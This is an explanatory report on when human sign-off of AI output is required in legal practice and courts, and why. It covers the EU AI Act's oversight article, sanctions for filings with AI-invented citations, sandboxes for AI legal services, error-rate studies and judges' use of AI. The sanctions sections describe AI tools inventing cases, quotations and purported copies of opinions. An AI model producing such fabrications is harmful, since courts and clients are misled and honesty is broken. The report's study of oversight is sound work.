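# Where human sign-off is still required for AI work in law, medicine and software, and why

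## What is a required human check, and what is it for?

Human sign-off means that a named person must approve the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it can take effect. A lawyer reads a brief that an AI drafted, checks the cases it cites and signs it, because the court will not accept an unsigned brief. A physician reviews prescription renewals that an AI has already marked as safe, and the pharmacy fills each one only after the physician approves it. An engineer reads a code change that an AI agent wrote and must approve it before it goes into the product.

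Different people require these checks for different reasons, even though the checks look alike from the outside. A good argument for dropping one may therefore not apply to another.

### Approving, watching, stopping and appealing

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for all of this, but it is loose. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), defines it as a person involved in one particular algorithmic decision. That person may have no power to block the decision, so many humans in the loop do not sign anything off.

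"Human oversight" is a broader term still. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for deliberate human activity to reduce an AI system's risks by monitoring the system and intervening when needed. The paper's hospital examples include a radiologist correcting the AI's report on one patient, a system designer watching for drift (a change in accuracy over time) across many patients, and a compliance officer ordering retraining based on patient reports. Of the three, only the radiologist could be giving sign-off, and only if the report cannot go out without their approval.

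Monitoring and sign-off differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing, for example because they have fallen asleep. Under monitoring, an output takes effect unless somebody objects, while under sign-off it has no effect until somebody agrees.

A power to stop the system also differs from sign-off, because an operator can halt a malfunctioning machine without having looked at any particular case. An appeal to a person comes after the output has taken effect, usually because someone complained. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), give the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform may take a post down automatically but must involve qualified staff when the user complains. They doubt that such late review is enough to undo the harm of a wrongful removal. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people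 a right not to be subject to automated decisions with legal or similar effects. That right has many exceptions, and where national law permits the automation, the safeguard is a right to human intervention. In practice, that can be much closer to an appeal than to sign-off.

Human checks differ in when they happen. In *prior review*, a person checks each output before it takes effect. In *retrospective review*, a person checks all outputs or a sample of them afterwards. In *autonomous use*, the output takes effect without a person checking that case first, though retrospective review and monitoring are still possible. Sign-off is supposed to involve prior review, but a signature proves only that someone approved the document, not that they read it.

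### Three grounds, and a test

People defend sign-off on three grounds. The *capability ground* is that a person catches errors the AI makes. The *liability ground* is that someone must be answerable when harm occurs, and able to pay or be disciplined for it. The *legitimacy ground* is that some decisions are acceptable only if a person makes them, however accurate the machine is.

Two questions help to tell these apart. Would anyone still want the check if the AI made no errors? Would anyone still want it if the AI did make errors, but someone else paid for all the harm and took any discipline that was due?

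Physicians are needed to check AI prescription renewals mainly because of the AI's limited capability. If the AI never renewed a drug wrongly, the physician would have no errors to catch, and most patients would probably be glad to skip the wait. If the AI did make errors but an insurer paid generously for every injury, patients would still want the physician's check, because compensation would not repair a damaged kidney.

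The brief comes out differently. A faultless AI would never invent a precedent, but a client could still use it to file a baseless suit against a rival, and the judge would want a person to punish for that. If the AI's vendor could bear the costs and the punishment instead, a good part of the case for the lawyer's signature would go. That is the liability ground. (Discipline has to be part of the thought experiment. A court that could collect money from an insurer but could bar nobody from practice would have lost something it cares about.)

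Criminal sentencing is the clearest example of the legitimacy ground. Crootof and colleagues suggest that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately than a judge, which they call "an immense if", the defendant's dignity and the need for reasons might still justify a central role for a human. Neither perfect accuracy nor full compensation would resolve that concern. They cite some evidence that the public shares it, from a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which the perceived legitimacy of a legal decision fell as the AI's involvement rose. But people in the study cared far more about whether the data had been gathered for that particular decision or aggregated by a third party, which somewhat weakens the point.

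A weakness of the test is that perfect accuracy would remove most of the liability ground as well as the capability ground, since errors cause much of the harm (though a correctly prescribed drug still has side effects). Isolating legitimacy therefore requires setting aside both grounds at once. Even then, people may want a human check for reasons unrelated to legitimacy, such as a reviewer wanting to keep the job.

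### Nine roles for the person in the loop

A human check can be required for several reasons at once. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and began to seize their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. The obvious reason was to reduce errors, though a reviewer who leaves 44% of accusations wrong is a poor safeguard, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest to begin with. The commitment could also give accused people someone to argue with and an official who has to answer for the result.

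Crootof and colleagues break the possible purposes down further, into nine roles. The roles fit the three grounds only in part.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example | Nearest ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a general answer to an unusual case, counter bias | A physician knows that this patient refuses blood transfusions | Capability |
| Resilience | Take over or shut down when the system fails | A pilot takes the controls from a faulty autopilot | Capability |
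| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A judge explains the length of a sentence | Legitimacy |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | A human decides a matter that would otherwise reduce someone to a data profile | Legitimacy |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A physician makes the final choice after reading software's advice | Liability |
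| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | An official ticks a box | None |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader approves each high-speed trade | Capability, where speed causes the harm |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | A profession insists that AI may only assist its members | None |
| Interface | Help people to deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details | None |

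These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision needs insight into how the machine reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who takes the blame needs only to be present. Crootof and colleagues call this person a "liability sponge", a term they take from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang.

This is why compliance is so hard to verify when a rule requires human review but doesn't state the reviewer's role. If the physician with the renewal queue is there to correct errors, the physician needs the patient's chart and enough time to read it, and the review should be judged by how many bad renewals it stops. If the purpose is accountability, a licence, an insurance policy and real authority over the outcome matter more. A clinic could meet the letter of the rule with a physician who approves a renewal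 every four seconds, and a regulator who had never stated the purpose would struggle to explain what was wrong.

Crootof and colleagues find that policymakers rarely state what role the human is meant to play. They propose that rulemakers name the role or, failing that, require whoever designs or deploys the system to name it. Some designers will resist, since few companies would want to write down that an employee is there to take the blame. Professions also have a reason to be vague, because a group that wants to protect its jobs will find it easier to talk about catching errors. That argument can work against the group, because if errors really are the problem, a regulator could also demand a better machine.

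### Where a requirement comes from

A *statute* is the hardest requirement to remove. France, for instance, bans automated decision-making in the judicial context, and no court administrator can waive the ban. Short of repeal, the usual way around a statute is a regulatory sandbox, in which a state suspends certain rules for a supervised test.

A *professional duty* applies to the licensed person, whatever software that person uses. Lawyers and physicians answer to bodies that can take away their licences.

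Under *product authorisation*, a regulator allows a manufacturer to sell a medical device for a stated use. If that use is to assist a clinician, a hospital that lets the device act alone is using it in a way the regulator did not approve.

A *contract or audit standard* can require a software company to show customers or auditors that a second person approves each code change. *Company policy* is the weakest source of such a requirement because management can change it at any time.

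The same check is often required by more than one source. An engineering manager may think of code approval as house policy and discover, on trying to abolish it, that the firm's largest customer requires it by contract. Crootof and colleagues point out that liability rules can also encourage an organisation to keep a person in the loop or discourage it from doing so, so it matters who is liable for harm even where no rule requires sign-off.

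### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, is the nearest thing to a general standard across sectors. It covers "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can qualify. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act and must be assessed by an outside body. Many medical devices qualify this way. The second is to have one of the uses listed in Annex III. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting, exam-scoring and credit-scoring software as examples of high-risk uses. Annex III does not include ordinary coding assistants.

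Under Article 14 the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
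- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

Every item in the list is something the overseer must be *able* to do. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to the task. The list does not require them to approve each output. The measures need only match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so monitoring and a working override could be enough for some systems.

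The drafters wrote one true sign-off rule, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Because the drafters wrote this rule for only one kind of system, it is difficult to read a general duty of case-by-case approval into the rest of the article.

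A company also cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to the draft guidelines. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the reasoning, a reviewer does not change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system, and systems already in the class need human oversight to comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

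Article 14 is also vague about its purpose. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Commenting on the 2021 draft, which had the same aim, Crootof and colleagues saw a mix of corrective and dignitary goals in a framework built for product safety. A provider can test whether an override button works, but it is much less clear how to test whether the button protects anybody's dignity. The Verfassungsblog article objects that the Act presumes overseers with almost superhuman capacities, and Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can leave people responsible for harm they have no real ability to prevent.

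Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were running late. The legislators did not change the wording of Article 14, but they allowed the Commission to limit how it and neighbouring articles apply to some Annex I products, including medical devices, where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

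Systems that reach the market before the new dates are also exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly. A scan-reading device that first goes on sale in the EU in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely, and so could new units of the same model, if the manufacturer leaves the design largely unchanged. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities.

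## Which legal tasks still need a lawyer's approval?

In the United States, the only legal work that someone must formally sign is the small part that goes to a court or, in a lawsuit, to the other side. No general rule requires a signature on every piece of AI-assisted research, contract or advice. A lawyer who uses AI for such work owes the client competence and decides how much checking that takes. People may also use AI for their own legal affairs without a lawyer, although the law limits what a company can sell them.

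| Task | Who must approve | Rule | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Nobody, until it goes into a filing or into advice | Duty of competence | Capability |
| Court filing | A lawyer on the case, or the party if they have no lawyer | Federal Rule 11 and state versions of it | Liability |
| Document review in a lawsuit | A lawyer signs the response as a whole, not each document | Federal Rule 26(g) | Liability |
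| Contract drafting | Nobody, if the parties write their own; otherwise the lawyer they hired | Duties of competence and supervision | Capability |
| Advice to clients | A lawyer in most of the US; often nobody in England | Bans on unauthorised practice | Capability and liability |

### What a signature on a court paper certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil cases in the US federal courts, requires at least one lawyer on the case to sign every pleading, motion and other paper. Many states have a similar rule. A party without a lawyer signs personally, and so can file AI-drafted papers without a lawyer's approval. Companies cannot represent themselves in federal court, so a lawyer must sign their papers. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

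Whoever presents the paper certifies four things, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry:

- they are not filing it for an improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- existing law supports its legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing the law;
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation;
- its denials of the other side's facts have a similar basis.

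When lawyers sign a brief, they promise more about the effort they put into checking it than about its accuracy. They have usually kept that promise if they read every case, even if they misjudged the law. Signing a brief unread arguably breaks it even when the brief has no errors, although this is unlikely to be discovered.

Careless AI users break the second certification. The landmark case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers relied on at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers stood by the decisions when challenged and submitted purported copies, also written by ChatGPT. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

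Only the first certification, which covers the signer's motives, would still matter if the AI made no mistakes. A judge can enforce the rule by fining the signer, making them pay the other side's fees or referring them to the bar.

Courts also apply the duty regardless of where an error came from. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) describes a reply brief that, according to the opposing side, cited two opinions and at least five quotations that did not exist. The federal appeals judges suspected AI but expected accurate work whether a machine or the lawyer had invented the citations. They struck the material, awarded fees and referred the lawyer to a conduct committee.

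The lawyer who signs a filing cannot pass the duty of inquiry to somebody else. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the Delaware Court of Chancery's version of Rule 11 by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". Florida has made part of this inquiry explicit by requiring filings to verify that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

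### Signing without checking

Lawyers can usually appear in a single case in a state where they aren't licensed if a local lawyer joins them. Often the out-of-state lawyers write the briefs and the local lawyer files them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, one local lawyer swore to remain responsible for a New York colleague's filings and to keep signing them with Rule 11 in mind.

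Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found in late 2026 that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct. Their brief, from the previous year, contained authorities that AI had invented. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of the lawyers. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

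The local lawyer's involvement failed as an error check in this case, because the false authorities reached the court and the court had to find them. It worked better as a way of holding someone accountable, since the judge had a locally licensed lawyer who accepted the blame, and a finding of misconduct can hurt a lawyer even without a fine.

The leniency is understandable, but it gives the next local lawyer an incentive to file a brief they haven't had time to check. If the brief arrives an hour before the deadline, they can refuse to file it and anger the client, or file it and apologise if anyone notices a problem.

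Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* describes a stricter ruling in Mississippi, where the local lawyers for both parties had signed filings with invented citations. The judge gave one of them credit for reporting himself to the bar and accepting responsibility, but still fined the local lawyers $1,000 each, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar, warning of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp". The lawyers who had drafted the filings paid $2,500 and $3,500.

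More lawyers' names on a filing do not necessarily mean more checking, because each lawyer can easily assume that another has looked up the cited decisions. In a case where one side had six lawyers of record, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) released one of them from further sanctions over defective filings and punished the others in proportion to their roles.

How courts treat lawyers seems to depend heavily on what the lawyers do after they are caught. The judge in *Mata* objected to the lawyers standing by their original brief as well as to the brief itself, and the federal appeals judges complained about their lawyer's lack of candour. In another case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware cited *Mata* and noted that the lawyer before it had taken full responsibility for his mistakes and had not been evasive. Giving credit for candour is sensible,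 but larger penalties might do more to make lawyers check their work beforehand. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that one Oregon lawyer was ordered to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs.

### Work that the lawyer checks as they see fit

Outside the courtroom, the main guidance is the American Bar Association's (ABA's) Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state adopts and enforces its own conduct rules, but most states base theirs on the ABA's model.

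Under the opinion, the duty of competence means that lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and cannot do. They must verify the output, but how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. Under the duty of supervision, managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI, train their staff and make reasonable efforts to ensure that people follow the rules. Lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's personal judgement.

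For *legal research*, this means that a lawyer has to approve an AI's memo on the law only when relying on it. A lawyer who asks an AI for ten possible arguments and discards nine doesn't need to verify those nine.

In *document review*, lawyers or software sort emails and files to find what one side must hand over in a lawsuit. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign the response as a whole, certifying a reasonable inquiry, but nobody has to approve each document. American judges have accepted machine sorting since 2012. Lawyers typically read a sample to estimate how much relevant material the software missed. Opinion 512 treats summaries of long contracts similarly. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a smaller set and found it accurate does not necessarily have to reread the full set by hand.

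Sampling suits document review because one missed email out of 100,000 rarely decides a case, and a court can order that accidentally releasing a privileged document does not waive the privilege. Sampling is less suited to a brief, which has perhaps 20 citations, because one invented case can discredit the rest.

*Contract drafting* needs even less formality. The parties' signatures make the contract binding, and a business doesn't break any professional rule by letting an AI write its supply agreement. If the business hires a lawyer, the lawyer is responsible for the draft.

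Test results suggest that a lawyer should still read an AI's draft. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives AI agents 120 legal tasks with documents and spreadsheets, and two AI models grade the results against a list of criteria for each task. The best agent in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 27.1% of the tasks. The second figure is much lower because a single miss keeps a task from passing in full. An agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all the criteria on a task with 35 independent ones about 27% of the time. Some of the missed criteria may be trivial, and human lawyers would miss some too. But a client who signs a draft no lawyer has read can't tell whether its misses are trivial.

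Opinion 512 comes closest to requiring a human when the task is advising clients, but it binds only lawyers. Separate rules stop software companies from giving that advice themselves.

### Leaving the lawyer out

Every US state bans the unauthorised practice of law. Definitions vary, but they usually centre on applying the law to another person's particular situation without a licence. People may represent themselves and may ask a chatbot for help. It is harder to say whether the company behind the chatbot is practising law.

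The official reasons for the ban are that an unlicensed adviser may be incompetent (the capability ground) and that a client has little recourse against one (the liability ground). Critics add that the ban protects lawyers' incomes, which is not one of the three grounds. Because state bans depend on who holds a licence, they generally offer no exemption to a company that shows its software makes fewer errors than lawyers do. A company could ask for an exemption on that basis if the bans rested on capability alone.

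A Texas statute excludes legal software and forms from the practice of law if they state clearly and conspicuously that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. This does little to address either reason for requiring a lawyer's approval, because a disclaimer does not make the software more accurate or give an injured customer someone to sue.

Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox in 2020 as a pilot, which it later extended to seven years. Approved companies may offer legal services that would otherwise be prohibited, and the categories include software with or without a lawyer's involvement. Companies report on their services and on complaints, so the regulator can judge them by recorded harm instead of by whether they hold a licence. Arizona's better-known 2021 reform let people who are not lawyers own law firms, but it left lawyers in charge of the legal work.

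England is more permissive. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation and appearing in court. General legal advice is not one of them, so a company can sell AI advice on an employment contract without a lawyer's approval. Debt recovery through the courts is reserved because it involves litigation.

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, from the first reminder letter up to the trial. The regulator stressed several safeguards. The system may not propose case law, because it might invent cases. It needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors remain accountable for what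 it does. At first a person checked every output, and the firm planned to move to checking samples.

A lawyer's signature normally combines liability, protection against errors and approval, but this arrangement separates them. The solicitors carry the liability, the ban on case law removes one of the most likely errors, and the client gives routine approval. A client can confirm that an invoice is genuine and unpaid, which matters a good deal in a debt claim, but is poorly placed to spot a legal mistake. Garfield's model therefore suits small, repetitive claims much better than it would suit something like a custody dispute.

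### What the count of invented citations shows

The best-known evidence for keeping lawyers in charge is French researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI "hallucinations", meaning invented or false material. It held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) described it on 23 November 2026 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About two-thirds appear to be American, based on October figures from Vaquill AI (2026) showing 1,492 of 2,184 cases in the United States.

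Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that most AI hallucination cases involve people who represent themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Most cases therefore provide no evidence about lawyers' checks. The pattern is similar in Britain. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or law-firm teams. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

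The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. But the latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin must still be adding older cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than it listed for the fourth quarter.

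Neither the total nor the trend gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. If people filed five times as many AI-assisted papers and the share with invented cases halved, the count would still grow to two and a half times its earlier level. A falling count could mean better models, more careful users or judges who no longer bother to write about the problem. The database also omits inventions that nobody noticed, because it includes only decisions in which a court discussed the matter and, with some exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on false material.

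Estimates of the missing number are rough. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, checked federal complaints by people without lawyers for AI-like style. Among complaints not written on standard forms, the study flagged a net 13.9% of those filed since generative AI became widespread. *Pro Se Automation* found that the share of federal civil cases filed without a lawyer, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from a historical 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. AI may well explain much of the rise, but the share alone cannot prove it. Style detectors are also easy to fool. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which paraphrasing cut detection of AI text from 70.3% to 4.6%.

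Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Lee expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now and still considers it significant. Both can be right, since a rare error can still waste a lot of a court's time. The database includes hundreds of cases in which a lawyer's approval failed to stop false material. How often approval succeeded is unknown, because a lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing leaves no court record.

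### How often the tools are wrong

Controlled tests can measure how often models invent citations because the total number of citations is known. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference. The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

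If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one invented citation about 22% of the time at the lowest rate and 74% of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. So every brief needed checking, even with the best of these models. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which makes checking slower.

These were the default models of the free ChatGPT service, and OpenAI has since moved to GPT-6.2 Astra. The 6.57% is therefore not a reliable estimate of today's rate, particularly for a tool that searches a legal database before it answers. But it does show that a new model can be worse than an old one at a particular task, so a firm cannot rely on a single test of its software through every update.

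An often-quoted Stanford study, published in 2025, found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialist research tools that retrieve real legal sources. As Stanford HAI explained, the errors included both invented cases and answers that described the law correctly but cited a source that did not support it. The study tested products that are now at least two years old, so its rates are out of date.

Sanctions orders are more recent but don't give error rates. A federal judge's *Sanctions Order* (2025), in a case against a pizza restaurant, dealt with fabricated citations from Descrybe.AI, a legal research tool. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports eight fake citations from a tool that court papers called one of the "most premier and frequently utilized." Lawyers therefore still have to check citations, even when they pay for a specialist tool.

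### Errors a program can catch

Much of that checking does not need a lawyer. Liu and colleagues also tested AI systems as citation checkers. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added AI-written summaries of cases, and let the checkers search the web and a free database of court opinions. Hicks adds two kinds of mistake that their test did not cover.

| Error | What it takes to find it | Share that GPT-5 found |
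|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist, or its name and reference do not match | A lookup in a complete database | More than 80% |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with the official page numbers | 52.8% |
| The quotation is altered | A comparison with the original text | 95.2% |
| A real case is misdescribed | A careful read of the case | 83.2% |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treat a decision | Not tested |
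| The argument needlessly hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Not tested |

The weak result for page numbers is mostly because the official numbering for many cases is available only through paid services. Missing data also causes false alarms. Across all error types, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but about 59% of its flags were wrong. Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model was wrong on only about 24% of its flags, but it found just 62.8% of the errors. At that level, a lawyer can use a checker to decide which passages to review, but a court could not safely reject a brief based on its flags alone.

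A database lookup is more dependable than a lawyer's check for catching invented cases, the crudest error, because a program doesn't tire partway through a long list of citations. The free service that Hicks describes compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. A court could run this check when a brief arrives and send the doubtful citations back to the filer, even one without a lawyer. It would have to ask about a missing case rather than assume it was invented, because free databases sometimes lack real cases. For this error, lawyers' ability is already a weak reason to require their approval.

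The *Leiske* case shows that a brief can misstate the law even if every decision it cites exists, so a lookup would not catch the error. The day after the other side complained of invented quotations, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. It still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the idea that the financial interests of fiduciaries (people who manage others' affairs) almost always align with those of the organisations they serve. Will found no such idea in the decision, which concerned the use of company money for personal benefit.

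Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the signer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa reports that in November 2026 the court ordered the signer to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

AI's limited ability is a stronger reason to require a lawyer's approval for errors like this, but only if the lawyer opens the case and reads it. That reason may weaken with time, since GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the misdescriptions in the test, and the checking agents found more than ten citation typos that human authors had left in briefs written before such models existed. However, many of the planted misdescriptions were cruder than what a skilled advocate would write. Lawyers are paid to read precedents in their client's favour,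 and there is no sharp line between a bold reading and a false one. Software can flag a passage as doubtful, but someone still has to decide whether to defend it before a judge.

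## Must a judge be human?

In the United States, England and the European Union, people still decide every contested court case. AI may do much of the work leading up to the decision, and some judges already use it to summarise filings and draft opinions. Private arbitration, in which the parties have someone other than a judge settle their dispute, has gone further. In one American scheme, an AI drafts the entire award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it.

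Liability is a weaker ground for requiring a human judge than for requiring a human lawyer. American judges are immune from damages suits over their rulings, and disciplinary bodies generally leave honest legal mistakes to the appeal courts. The case for a human judge therefore depends mostly on capability and legitimacy, and their relative importance varies with the task.

| Task | What AI may do | Main rule | Main ground for a human check |
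|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the record | Write the summary | Guidance for judges | Capability |
| Drafting an opinion | Write a draft, but not decide the outcome | Guidance for judges | Capability and legitimacy |
| Scoring a defendant's risk | Produce a score that the judge may consider | *State v. Loomis* in Wisconsin; data protection law and the AI Act in the EU | Capability and legitimacy |
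| Deciding a small claim | Draft an arbitration award, if both sides agree | The parties' agreement and arbitration law | Legitimacy, which the parties can partly waive |
| Deciding guilt or liability in court | Assist the judge | Constitutions and national statutes | Legitimacy |

### Summaries and drafts

Most of the rules for judges are advisory. *SB 574* (2026), a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the state's Standard 10.80 for judges who use generative AI in their cases. Judges should keep confidential information out of public AI systems and take reasonable steps to correct errors, including those in material their staff prepared. They should also consider disclosing AI use in anything they write for the public.

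The October 2025 version of the English judiciary's guidance accepts AI as useful for summarising long texts but advises against using it for legal research and analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name. Interim guidance issued for the US federal courts in July 2025 allows AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases.

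Drafting an opinion is hard to separate from deciding the case, and a judge's signature doesn't show whether the judge did both. A judge who reads the filings, makes up their mind and then asks an AI to write up the result has clearly decided the case, but one who asks for a draft first and finds it convincing may not have, even after reading every word.

Without disclosure, litigants usually can't find out which happened unless the AI makes a conspicuous mistake. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk that the company Learned Hand built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the committee counted active pilots in at least nine other states. An earlier draft of the California bill would have required judges to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI in a ruling. The successive drafts on CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that legislators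 removed this requirement. They instead told the state's Judicial Council to revisit Standard 10.80.

Errors in two federal rulings came to light in 2025. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misstated case outcomes. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that had paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The original order misquoted the law and named plaintiffs who were not in the case.

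Both judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, which he published that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and a law clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write a draft. Both chambers had issued the documents before doing their usual checks. Wingate said a second clerk would now review every draft and staff would attach printed copies of the cited cases.

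These are failures of sign-off on the capability ground, and the new checks address them as such. The checks would do nothing about a judge who adopted an accurate AI draft without much thought. Such a draft would have gone unnoticed, so nobody would have complained about it.

### When a score becomes the decision

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated Loomis as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the formula was a trade secret.

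The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016) but limited how judges may use the program. Judges may consider its scores when deciding, for example, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but may not use them to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges about the program's weaknesses, including its secrecy and questions about whether it overrates the risk of minority offenders.

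Enforcing this rule depends on the judge's own account. The judge in *Loomis* said the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and nobody could verify that by repeating the hearing without them.

A broader European rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, gives people a right against significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

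In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the lender, which had never seen the formula, would be unable to explain it.

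The German court that referred the *SCHUFA* case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor. How often decisions follow a score is better evidence of reliance than the decision-maker's explanation. If a court's judges departed from a risk score in only two cases out of a thousand, their written reasons would be weak evidence that they had decided independently. However, the ruling does not settle the question for criminal sentencing, because a separate EU directive governs data in criminal justice.

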